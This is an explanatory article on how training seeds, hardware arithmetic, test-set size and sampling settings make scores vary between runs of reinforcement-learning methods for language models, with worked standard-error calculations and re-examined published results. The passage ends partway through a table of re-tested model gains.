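# Seed variance and hyperparameter sweeps in comparisons of reward-driven training methods

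## Why do two runs of the same training recipe give different results?

Reinforcement learning methods train a model by reward. The model acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring actions become more likely. This repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of steps. For large language models, where an action is a written answer, two forms are common. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people prefer, usually as predicted by a second model trained on human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check each answer, for instance against the known solution of a mathematics problem. GRPO, a widely used method for language models, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and treats an answer as good when its score is above the group's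 average.

Researchers who propose a new reward-driven training method usually train one model with the old method and one with the new, test both on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them), and report which scored higher. But training twice with the *same* method also gives two different scores. Unless we know how much those scores usually differ, it is hard to tell whether a gap between the old and new methods comes from the methods themselves.

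A *run* is one complete training of a model from a fixed starting point. The *training seed* is the number that starts the random generators used in training, and the *evaluation seed* starts those used in testing the trained model. A *configuration* is one full set of hyperparameters, which are settings, such as learning rate, that researchers fix before training. A *sweep* is a set of runs that tries many configurations, and a *grid* is a sweep over every combination of listed values. The *between-run standard deviation* is how far one run's score typically falls from the mean when only the training seed changes. The *standard error* is the typical error of a reported average, and it shrinks as the average includes more independent runs or questions. A *point* is one percentage point of accuracy or win rate.

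### How a small difference grows

In reward-driven training, the model generates its own examples, so two runs can learn from different data, whereas two ordinary supervised runs see the same examples, perhaps in a different order. Suppose a model solves a prompt one time in ten, and GRPO samples eight answers. With probability 0.9⁸, about 43%, all eight are wrong. Their rewards are then equal, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. If two runs have identical weights, then about half the time one will have a right answer to reinforce at this prompt and the other won't. After the update their weights differ, so they generate different answers at the next step and learn from those.

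In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) rely on this loop to keep similar policies (models seen as rules for choosing actions) similar. Policies that stay close together produce similar data, which leads to similar updates and keeps them close. The loop doesn't correct policies that have already drifted apart. When noise enters also matters, at least in theory. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, a 2026 analysis of RLVR without supervision, random noise that enters during the first stretch of growth is amplified almost fully.

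Differences between runs can grow during training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model 20 times with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, but they also measured how often the model admitted failure when it had failed. The between-run standard deviation of that rate was 6 percentage points after 15 training steps, 14 after 150 and 18.5 after 300. The ranking of the runs at step 150 barely predicted their ranking at step 300 (a rank correlation of 0.14), so the spread did not grow simply because each run kept moving in a direction set at the start.

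A second experiment by Feng and colleagues isolated one cause, the random draws used to generate answers during training. They saved the complete state of a run at step 150, including the weights, the optimiser, the random generators and the order of the remaining data. They then continued the run ten times, changing only the random draws for future answers. Of eight such tests, the one with the widest spread produced final admission rates from 11% to 88%. Half of the tests tracked a neutral phrase instead of the admission, and the median standard deviation across all eight was 10 percentage points. Solve rates varied less, ranging from 46% to 72% on 100 puzzles in the test with the widest spread.

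### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

Sampled answers are one of five sources of randomness. The initial weights are another. A robot controller usually starts from random weights, whereas reward-driven training of a language model starts from an existing model. If all runs share that model, their initial weights differ only in added parts, such as the small adapter matrices that many lightweight fine-tuning recipes train. Data order is a third source, because shuffling changes which prompts come first. The environment can be a fourth, when a simulator places objects at random or a game deals cards.

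The fifth source is hardware arithmetic. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digit. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many units and may combine the partial sums in a different order each time. Feng and colleagues isolated the effect of this rounding by processing the same batch of 32 answers in six ways, from 32 portions of one answer to a single portion of 32. In exact arithmetic, all six would give the same update. With the training seed fixed, the six runs ended with admission rates from 19% to 85% and solve rates from 33% to 46%. When they ran one of these set-ups five more times, the results were identical to the last bit. So even when rounding is perfectly repeatable, an engineer who changes the portion size to save memory is in effect changing the seed.

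Holding one of these sources constant removes less variation than that source produces on its own. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a study of ordinary language-model pretraining, the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Each figure comes from five models, so the differences between them mean little, but either source alone produced nearly the whole spread. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Training noise alone produced 77% of the full standard deviation, initial weights alone 67% and data order alone 51%.

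A seed controls only the parts of training that the code connects to it. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the initial weights but never reached the data-shuffling routine, so runs with three different seeds went through the training set in the same order. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) notes that if training stops at a time limit, a faster or less busy machine completes more rounds with the same seed.

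How closely a same-seed repeat matches the original therefore depends on the set-up. In *GzDRL* (2026), a robotics simulator built to be deterministic, five runs with the same seed gave coinciding learning curves, while runs with five different seeds gave widely scattered ones. The match was close but not exact in *LODESTAR* (Hsu, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which used GRPO to train a small language model to write one short text for the prompt of a second, unchanged model that answers questions from retrieved passages. The score was F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer from 0 to 1, averaged over five benchmarks. Three runs that differed only in how a seed grouped and ordered the training questions scored 0.5343, 0.5283 and 0.5390, a standard deviation of 0.0054. A repeat of the first run with the identical training file scored 0.5333, 0.0010 below the original.

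That comparison suggests that the data seed mattered more than random variation in execution, but one repeat is weak evidence. If same-seed repeats varied as much as runs with new seeds, two of them would still land within 0.0010 of each other about one time in ten. Hsu and colleagues also report that the gain from their method is more than ten times the noise, which is true if the noise is the 0.0010 difference between same-seed runs. But a claim about a method should be judged against the variation between seeds, which is 0.0054, and the average gain of 0.0191 is about three and a half times that.

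Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, trained a stock-trading agent with PPO, an older standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Across five runs with the same seed on the same device, returns ranged from 83 percentage points below a passive benchmark to 307 above it. The initial weights were identical to the last bit, which leaves the order of arithmetic on the processor as the source of the differences. Lin and colleagues suggest that, because the agent holds its 15 top-scoring stocks, a last-digit difference can swap one stock for another, and the changed trade then alters the data for the next update, but they did not measure this. Some of the spread comes from using return as the measure, since two of their agents could share nearly all their holdings and still differ by 311 percentage points.

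Engineers can make a run with a given seed repeatable by forcing the arithmetic into a fixed order, though this makes training somewhat slower. Repeatability helps with debugging but doesn't reduce the spread across seeds, so a repeatable run may still owe an unusually good result to its seed.

### Three layers of variation

Testing the finished model adds two more sources of random variation to those from training. A language model usually samples its answers, so it can solve a question on one attempt and miss it on the next. The benchmark's questions are also only some of the many its makers could have written, and a different set of equal average difficulty would suit some models better and others worse.

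*WinDOM* (2026), which trains a small model to find items on a computer screen, lets us compare the variation from repeated testing, training seeds and the choice of tasks. It tested one GRPO-trained model three times, always taking the most probable output instead of sampling. The model got exactly 278 of 510 tasks right each time, so repeated testing added no variation. Three training seeds gave scores that differed by 0.4 points on the same tasks and by up to 0.9 points on other tests. The choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, and re-testing on the same 510 tasks can't reveal it. For a score near 55% on 510 independent tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points.

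Variation between training runs can also be larger than the error from the choice of test items. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), using 1,000 test items implied an error of ±3.4 points, and variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. An error bar is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which source of variation it covers. *Projected Distillation* (2026) is unusually explicit about this. Some of its error bars come from repeatedly sampling a single trained model and show only that the measurement would repeat, while others come from three training seeds and give evidence about the method.

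*WinDOM* switches off sampling, which removes one layer of randomness, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing so for that purpose. Suppose a model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. If the model must always give its likelier answer, it will always be right on questions where that chance was above one half and always wrong where it was below. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller instead recommends sampling several answers per question and averaging their scores. For language models, the result is often reported as avg@k, the average over k answers per question, which estimates pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is right. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested nine fixed models 20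 times each and found that single tests on small question sets were unstable.

The score also varies from one checkpoint to the next within a run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages each run's last few checkpoints before comparing seeds, so that this variation is not mistaken for a difference between runs.

### The variance of an average score

One formula holds the three layers together. Suppose a researcher trains S runs of a method, tests each on the same n questions, and samples k answers per question. If the chance effects are independent of one another, the variance of the method's average score is

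$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y})=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{question}}}{S\,n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{S\,n\,k}$$

The square root of this quantity is the standard error. The formula comes from generalizability theory, a branch of statistics developed around exam scores, and Reveron-Fonseca (2026) applied it to reinforcement learning in *Memory or a Clock?*. The audit used XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world where an agent that sees only the cells in front of it must pick up a red ball within 32 steps. Maps correspond to exam questions and attempts to answers. Reveron-Fonseca trained an LSTM, which carries a memory from step to step, and an MLP, which has no memory, with 30 seeds each. Each trained model attempted 64 test maps once, then three more times with fresh evaluation seeds. On the first attempt, the LSTM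 succeeded on an average of 84.0% of maps and the MLP on 58.9%.

The table applies the variances that Reveron-Fonseca estimated for the MLP to a single run with one attempt per map.

| Term | What it captures | Shrinks with | Two methods on the same questions | Size for the MLP, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Luck in training that shifts the whole score | S | Remains | 5.7 |
| Question | Questions that are hard for every run | n | Shared difficulty cancels | 3.8 |
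| Run × question | Questions that happen to suit one run | S and n | Remains | 1.7 |
| Answer | Luck in a single attempt | S, n and k | Remains | 4.5 |

These sizes combine as squares. Without the question term, which is the same for every run on these maps, they give √(5.7² + 1.7² + 4.5²), or about 7.4 points of scatter between the scores of different seeds. The answer term accounts for 37% of the variance. It accounted for 16% with the LSTM, because the LSTM's runs differed more in real skill and its attempts depended less on chance.

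The run term is divided only by S, so adding attempts or maps doesn't reduce it. Unlimited attempts per map would cut the MLP's scatter from 7.4 points to 5.9, and unlimited maps would cut it to 5.7 but no further. Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a fresh evaluation seed affects each question separately, so its effects average out over many questions, whereas a training seed changes the model that answers all of them. With a single run, the term is at full size and cannot be estimated. Miller's error bars use only questions and answers, so they suit a claim about one trained model but are too narrow for a claim about the training method.

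Sampling more answers per question reduces variance most where the answer term dominates. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, going from one answer to two removes a third of the variance of one model's score, four answers remove half, and no number can remove more than two thirds. The effect of evaluation noise depends on the measure too. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each run had "acquired" the task, meaning that its success rate had passed a threshold twice in succession during training. Replaying the saved checkpoints changed this yes-or-no verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs, and evaluation noise made up 76% of the verdict's variance.

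Comparing two methods on the same questions cancels out differences in difficulty that affect both methods equally. The variance from the choice of questions drops out entirely if the claim is only about those questions, but some remains in a claim about questions in general, because some questions suit one method better than the other. Miller shows that the reduction in variance depends on how far the same questions are hard for both models. In the XLand-MiniGrid audit, estimating the gap between the networks with a 95% interval of ±5 points takes 21 pairs of runs if the claim covers only the 64 test maps, and 178 pairs if it covers maps in general. Sharing training seeds does not give the same benefit as sharing questions. Reveron-Fonseca gave both networks the same 30 seeds, yet the variance of the gap was about 0.013, roughly the sum of the two networks' separate variances, as expected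 from unrelated seeds.

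## How large are the differences between runs?

Researchers measure the between-run standard deviation by training one configuration several times. In the best-known early case, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the training seed. They used TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They then split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two average curves were far apart, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. If the curves had been labelled as two different algorithms, readers could easily have concluded that one was better.

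Both groups came from the same configuration, so the difference is a false positive, and a sound test should produce one this strong in only about 1 of 600 splits. The p-value is an average over the whole training curve, not a test of final scores, and with five runs per group it depends heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so a test that compared the observed gap with the gap in every other split could never give a p-value below 1/126, or about 0.008. The experiment shows that two averages of five runs can look like results from two different algorithms, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

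The spread also depends on the task. Henderson and colleagues ran PPO with default settings five times each on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The average return was 2,201 on HalfCheetah, with a standard error of 323, and 2,790 on Hopper, with a standard error of 62. Multiplying the standard errors by √5 gives between-run standard deviations of about 722 and 139, or 33% and 5% of the averages.

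For language models, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the entire RLHF pipeline from earlier OpenAI work on summarising Reddit posts. The pipeline has three stages: supervised fine-tuning on human summaries, training a reward model on human preferences, and PPO against that reward model. They ran all three stages with four seeds at each of three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and measured how often GPT-3.5 preferred the model's summary to a human one.

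Two features of this design are still uncommon. The seeds cover every stage, so the results include chance variation in the fine-tuned model and the reward model, which a shared starting point would hold fixed. Huang and colleagues also used a single learning rate, instead of running a separate sweep for each stage as OpenAI had, and kept failed runs in the analysis. In a sweep, a failed run is usually discarded along with its configuration, so nobody learns whether the setting or the seed caused the failure.

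### Spreads measured in 2026

More recent studies differ in what they repeat. *SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to answer questions with the help of a search engine, and ran each of three methods with five seeds. *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that improves machine-learning code. The study repeated only the reinforcement learning stage, starting every run from the same fine-tuned model, as *WinDOM* did. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write competition programs, starting all runs at a given model size from the same model. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) also used programming problems, but trained in chains of ten 20-step campaigns, each starting where the last ended. It compared GRPO with REINFORCE, a simpler update rule that does not compare an answer with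 others in its group.

| Study | Model | Training method | Seeds | Test | Reported spread, in points | As a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Two reinforcement learning methods | 5 each | Average of seven question-answering sets | SD 0.8 for both | 0.8 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Supervised fine-tuning | 5 | Same | SD 0.7 | 0.7 |
| *WinDOM* | Qwen3.5-2B | GRPO | 3 | Three sets of screen tasks (2,000, 1,530 and 510) | Ranges 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 | About 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
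| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GRPO variants, with and without extra rewards for single steps | 3 each | 25 tasks, ten attempts each | SD 0.6 with, 1.0 without | 0.6 and 1.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7B | GRPO variant | 3 per reward setting | LiveCodeBench | SD about 0.7–1.0 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 32B | GRPO variant | 3 per reward setting | LiveCodeBench | SD 0.5 or less | 0.5 or less |
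| Lin | Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 5 | Programming problems | 95% interval for the mean, 15.7 to 25.1 | About 6 |
| Lin | Qwen2.5-7B | REINFORCE | 5 | Programming problems | 95% interval for the mean, 5.2 to 18.3 | About 8 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | 1,000 Greek questions | SD 4.4, range 7.7 | 4.4 |

The last column puts the figures on one scale. For three runs, the standard deviation is always between 0.50 and 0.58 times the range. Lin computed intervals by bootstrap, repeatedly drawing five runs at random from the five available, with repeats allowed, and recording how the mean varies. With five runs, such an interval is roughly 1.6 standard deviations wide. Three of the five GRPO chains ended at 11.3%, 19.1% and 25.4%, which is consistent with a standard deviation of about 6 points.

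Most of the reinforcement learning results have standard deviations of 1 point or less, while Lin's are six to eight times as large. The small figures may not be typical. In the runs by Yu and colleagues without the extra rewards, three separately trained models scored 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, each on 250 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, chance alone would give a standard deviation of √(0.48 × 0.52 / 250), or about 3.2 points. On ten further tasks with 100 attempts in total, it would give 5 points, but the reported figure is 1.0. Chance adds little variation when a model solves a task almost always or almost never, so such close agreement is possible if nearly all the tasks are like that. Three runs can also agree by coincidence. In both cases, it would be unsafe to assume that noise in another study of agents is only 1 point.

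### One configuration, three scores

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek. The training was supervised, using worked examples and no reward, so the result does not measure reinforcement learning, but it shows in unusual detail what can make up a large spread between runs.

Accuracy had not improved over the original model, and the team spent several weeks treating this as a problem with the training data and building five more datasets. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the initial adapter weights and the order of the data. The hyperparameters and test questions stayed fixed, and the model always gave its most probable output. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe the team had measured, and it overturned five conclusions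 they had already written down. One 6.9-point effect of the training recipe survived because it rested on 15 separately trained models. Confirming the others would have taken more seeds than the team could run.

The low-scoring run fell behind mainly on logic questions, where it scored 35.6, against 56.2 and 54.0 for the other two. If the overall score weights mathematics, common sense and logic equally, logic accounts for about 6.5 of the 7.6 points that separate this run from the others. The run also left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% for the others. When that line was missing, the scoring program had to look for an answer in the rest of the text.

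In the logic questions, the model judges whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the logic score is the average success rate across the three kinds. In one pair of runs that differed only in seed, success on the true statements fell from 84.7% to 17.3% because the model had drifted towards answering "unknown". Success on the other two kinds did not change. A drop of this size lowers the logic score by about 22 points and the overall score by about 7.5, which is nearly the whole gap between the good and bad runs. The team thinks the model's answering habit changed, not its ability. Other properties of the three models were much more stable. All three reasoned in Greek, with typical lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words.

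A standard deviation describes these scores poorly. Their mean is 73.8 and their standard deviation is 4.4, but no run came within 2 points of the mean. Two runs scored within 0.2 points of each other and the third failed, which suggests a tight cluster with occasional failures below it. The team estimates that roughly one run in three fails, but with one failure in three runs, the usual 95% interval for a proportion is 1% to 91%.

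### What makes the spread larger or smaller

A small experiment can easily miss occasional failures. If a method normally scores 76 but one run in ten scores 8 points lower, three runs will contain no failure 73% of the time (0.9³), and the method will look very stable. If the method is compared with an exact copy of itself, using three runs for each, the two groups will contain different numbers of failures 41% of the time. Each extra failure in a group lowers that group's average by 2.7 points. Listing all six scores makes these failures obvious, while reporting only a mean and standard deviation hides them.

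Lin reports a more extreme failure in a test of GRPO with an early-stopping rule that ended each campaign near the step where the previous one had peaked. One of three chains solved 33–34% of problems after its eighth and ninth campaigns, then fell to 0% in the tenth. The other two chains ended at 28.1% and 22.8%, so one bad campaign lowered the average from about 25% to 17%.

An unusually good run can mislead in the same way. Lin also tested CARE, a method that chooses, between campaigns, which version of the model to keep and how to continue. With REINFORCE and three seeds, CARE appeared to be 14.1 points ahead of plain training, although elsewhere the paper gives the early lead as 4 to 6 points. Adding two more seeds reduced the lead to about 2 points, and Lin traced the original lead to a single high-scoring chain.

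Scores vary more between runs when a model knows the answer but does not present it in the format the scoring program expects. Reinforcement learning may reduce these format failures, since the reward can depend on the required format. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a later stage of RLVR cut the rate of missing answer lines in one model from 24% to 2.5%. A lower average rate leaves less room for runs to differ, though it does not guarantee that they will agree more closely.

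The evidence on model size is mixed, so size alone is a poor guide to how many points of noise to expect. Zheng and colleagues found a smaller spread at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and suggest that smaller models are more sensitive to initialisation. The pattern held across three reward settings, so chance is a less likely explanation, but the two models had also been fine-tuned differently beforehand. Lin found the opposite with REINFORCE, where the 95% interval was 7.4 points wide for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.1 points wide for a 7-billion-parameter one. However, the smaller model averaged only 4.9%, and scores that close to zero have little room to vary. The Greek study found a large spread with a 35-billion-parameter model.

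Longer training gives runs more time to diverge. In the Countdown experiment described earlier, the spread in how often models admitted failure tripled between steps 15 and 300. Scores can differ widely between runs when training improves a model and then damages it. In a single 200-step REINFORCE run by Lin, success rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps and fell to nearly zero by step 200. Two runs could follow this curve, one slightly ahead of the other, and be tens of points apart when training stops. After the switch to GRPO, scores still fell from their peak, ending the 20-step campaigns an average of about 17 points below it. Length matters much less when training is stable. The runs by Zheng and colleagues, which used a learning rate about one-seventh of Lin's, still had standard deviations of about 1 point or less after 6,000 steps.

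Small test sets add variation of their own. Among sets whose questions take several searches to answer, Ma and colleagues found standard deviations of 2.2 to 2.8 points on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions, and 0.9 to 1.5 on the other three, which have at least 2,417 each. On three large sets of simpler questions, the figures were 0.6 to 1.0. The average over all seven sets had a standard deviation of 0.8 points for either reinforcement learning method. If chance variation were independent between sets, the seven separate standard deviations would imply about 0.5, so some runs were apparently better on all the sets. Smaller test sets do not always show more variation, however. The smallest range in *WinDOM*, 0.4 points, came from its smallest test set, where it amounts to two tasks out of 510.

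The variation between runs can depend as much on what researchers measure as on how many questions they use. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, Zheng and colleagues separated programs that gave wrong answers from those that ran out of time or memory. For the 32-billion-parameter model trained with the strictest tests, the share of wrong answers was 49.0% with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with only 0.2 points for the success rate on the full benchmark. Part of this difference is due to the smaller number of hard problems, but a claim about how a model fails may still need more runs than a claim about how often it succeeds.

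Supervised fine-tuning does not reliably vary less between runs than reinforcement learning either. Ma and colleagues suggest that it does, but their figures for the two methods are 0.7 and 0.8 points, and five runs per method are too few to distinguish values that close. The Greek result is a clear counterexample to a general rule that supervised fine-tuning varies less.

### How far can these figures be trusted?

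Three runs say very little about a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the true value σ lies with 95% confidence in the range

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\;\le\;\sigma\;\le\;s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where s is the standard deviation measured from n runs, and the two χ² values are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, the limits are 0.52 and 6.3 times the measured value. For five runs they are 0.60 and 2.9, and for twenty runs 0.76 and 1.5. A reported spread of 1 point from three seeds is therefore compatible with a true spread of 6 points. For the Greek study, the interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even this is optimistic when runs occasionally fail, since the formula assumes a bell curve.

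If the three methods tested by Ma and colleagues share one underlying spread, pooling their 15 runs narrows the estimate of that spread to between about 0.55 and 1.3 points. This is the most precise estimate in the table, but it covers only one model on one group of tests.

Published spreads are also biased towards small ones. Authors usually add seeds to defend a result, and a table in which the new method stays ahead is more likely to reach the paper than one in which its lead disappears. Ma and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, Yu and colleagues and *WinDOM* all present their repeated runs as support for their main findings. This does not make their numbers wrong. *WinDOM* also repeated only its best configuration, so the runner-up's spread is unknown. On the set of 1,530 tasks, the best configuration led the runner-up by 0.6 points, which is no more than its own range across seeds.

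Starting every run from the same fine-tuned model also lowers the measured spread, because it leaves out random variation in the fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their figure suits a claim about the reinforcement learning stage applied to that particular model, but it is too small for a claim about the full recipe.

The two studies with large spreads have their own bias, because they were partly meant to report instability. Researchers who found a moderate spread and no surprising result would have had less reason to publish. Decisions about unfinished runs can also distort the figures. Lin left one 3-billion-parameter GRPO chain out of an average because it failed in its last campaign. Excluding a chain does no harm if it stopped because of a hardware fault, but if training broke down, excluding it removes the kind of run that makes the spread large.

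## How much can a benchmark of a few dozen questions tell?

Many comparisons of reasoning models use problems from school mathematics contests. The most common is AIME, an American invitational exam with 30 questions a year. AIME'24 and AIME'25 are the 2024 and 2025 editions. AMC'23, from an easier contest, usually has 40 questions, and MATH500 has 500 problems of mixed difficulty. On a 30-question test, one more correct answer raises a single-attempt score by 3.3 percentage points, which is more than many of the gains papers report.

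### Two errors in one score

Suppose a trained model always solves 6 of 30 questions, solves another 6 half the time and never solves the other 18. Its average accuracy is (6 + 3)/30, or 30%. If it gives one answer per question, only the 6 uncertain questions can change the result. Each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the standard error from sampling answers is √(6 × 0.25)/30, or 4.1 points. Two tests of the same model could easily give 27% and 33%. Averaging 32 answers per question divides this error by √32, to 0.7 points.

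The score also depends on which questions happen to be in the contest. The model's solve rates (1, 0.5 and 0) have a standard deviation of 0.40 around their mean. For 30 questions drawn from a large pool with the same mix, the standard error is 0.40/√30, or 7.3 points. Sampling more answers measures the solve rate on each question more precisely but doesn't reduce this error, because the number of questions stays the same. The squares of this error and the error from sampling answers add, as in the variance formula given earlier.

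| Questions | Answers per question | Error from sampling answers, in points | Error from the choice of questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| 30 | 8 | 1.4 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 30 | 32 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 32 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

One answer to each of 500 questions gives a far more precise estimate of a model's general ability than 32 answers to each of 30 questions, with about half as many answers in total.

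The relevant error depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model scores 30% on AIME'24, the 30 questions are fixed, so only the error from sampling the model's answers counts. Wang compares this case to a driving test whose questions are public. If the claim is that the model can solve 30% of contest problems at this level, the error from the choice of questions counts too. The 95% interval then runs from about 16% to 44%, even with 32 answers per question.

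Much of the error from the choice of questions cancels when two models answer the same ones. Suppose further training raises the model's chance on each of the 6 uncertain questions from 50% to 75% and changes nothing else. Its accuracy rises from 30% to 35%. With one answer per question from each model, the sampling error of the gain is 5.4 points, so a single test could easily miss the gain or show a loss. With 32 answers per question, the sampling error falls to 1.0 point. The error from the choice of questions is 1.8 points, but it would be 10.8 if the two models were tested on different questions. With 32 answers per question, the 5-point gain therefore has a combined standard error of 2.1 points. This is fairly good evidence of improvement on contest problems in general, even though neither model's own score is known to within 14 points.

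Wang measured these errors across many pairs of models and found much the same pattern in real comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two models near 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach p < 0.05 if each gives one answer per question and the analysis ignores that both answered the same questions. Comparing question by question and averaging many answers reduces this to 2–4 points. On MATH500, the question error of a difference is typically less than half the single-answer sampling error. Extra answers are therefore often well worth generating for a comparison, although they do little to show how good either model is at mathematics.

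### Twenty tests of nine models

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* measured this noise by testing nine models on AIME'24, AMC'23 and MATH500 with 20 evaluation seeds each. Six had 1.5 billion parameters and three had 7 billion. Five were trained with reinforcement learning, all starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which had been trained to imitate a larger reasoning model's answers.

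The paper's text gives the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 points, but 15 can't be right for AIME'24, which has 30 questions. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong result is at most 0.5, reached when the chance of success is one half. If the 30 questions are answered independently, the standard deviation of the average can't exceed 0.5/√30, or 9.1 points. The limit is 7.9 points for 40 questions and 2.2 for 500. A figure caption in the same paper gives variation of "upto 15%" on AIME'24 and 13% on AMC'23, which makes sense as the gap between the lowest and highest of 20 scores. Twenty draws from a bell curve typically span 3.7 standard deviations, so ranges of 5 to 15 points would correspond to standard deviations of about 1.3 to 4.

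A later table in *A Sober Look* does give standard deviations, over ten evaluations with sampling settings tuned for each model. For the same nine models on AIME'24, they range from 3.2 to 7.7 points and average about 6. This is well below 15 but still large. If the standard deviation is 6 points, the difference in score between two single tests of the *same* model has a standard deviation of more than 8.

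Two of the standard deviations reported for MATH500 also exceed this limit. They are 5.5 and 6.5 points, each from three evaluations, but random variation that is independent across 500 questions would produce a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points. Three evaluations give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Something that affected many questions at once must have changed between those evaluations, and the paper does not identify it.

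### Temperature, hardware and the advice to average ten tests

Sampling settings can change the average itself. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours the most probable next word, and at zero it always picks that word. *A Sober Look* raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and found that average accuracy varied by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better peak scores but more variation between seeds. Varying top_p, which excludes the least likely words, changed accuracy by up to 8 points. The same models also scored differently across five computer clusters, by up to 8 points for one 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME'24 and 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

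Chance alone would produce some of these differences. If one test has a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of ten tests has a standard error of 1.9 points. With no real differences, the gap between the highest and lowest of eleven such averages would usually be about 6 points, and the gap for five would be about 4.4 points. The 15-point effect of temperature is clearly larger than that, but the 6-point difference between clusters is not. The two 8-point figures are harder to judge because each is the largest among several models.

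In practice, copying a rival's score from its paper is risky because test settings vary. The published evaluations that *A Sober Look* collected used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and between 1 and 64 answers per question. A new model tested at its best temperature could appear to beat an equally good old one tested at zero.

*A Sober Look* recommends running at least ten evaluations on small benchmarks and reporting the mean and standard deviation. It also recommends tuning the temperature for each model, allowing long outputs and using each model's intended prompt format. The error falls smoothly with the square root of the number of evaluations, so scores don't suddenly become reliable at ten. If two models each have ten evaluations with a standard deviation of 6 points, the gap between their averages has a standard error of 2.7 points. Ten evaluations are then enough to detect an 8-point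 gap on those questions, but not a 3-point gap.

### Which gains survived the re-test?

*A Sober Look* then re-tested published models under one standard set-up, with ten evaluations on the AIME and AMC sets and three on the larger ones. The table shows seven models that other teams trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B by reinforcement learning. The starting model scored 28.7% on AIME'24 and 22.3% on AIME'25. The standard errors are calculated from the reported standard deviations and cover only the sampling of answers.

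| Model | Gain on AIME'24, in points | Standard error | Gain on AIME'25, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | 2.4 | −1.0 | 2.1 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | 2.9 | +0.4 | 2.4 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 | 2.1 | +2.4 | 2.6 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 | 2.4 | +1.7 | 2.1 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | 2.3 | +1.7 | 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | 2.0 | +4.7 | 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | 2.6 | +8.0 | 2.1 |

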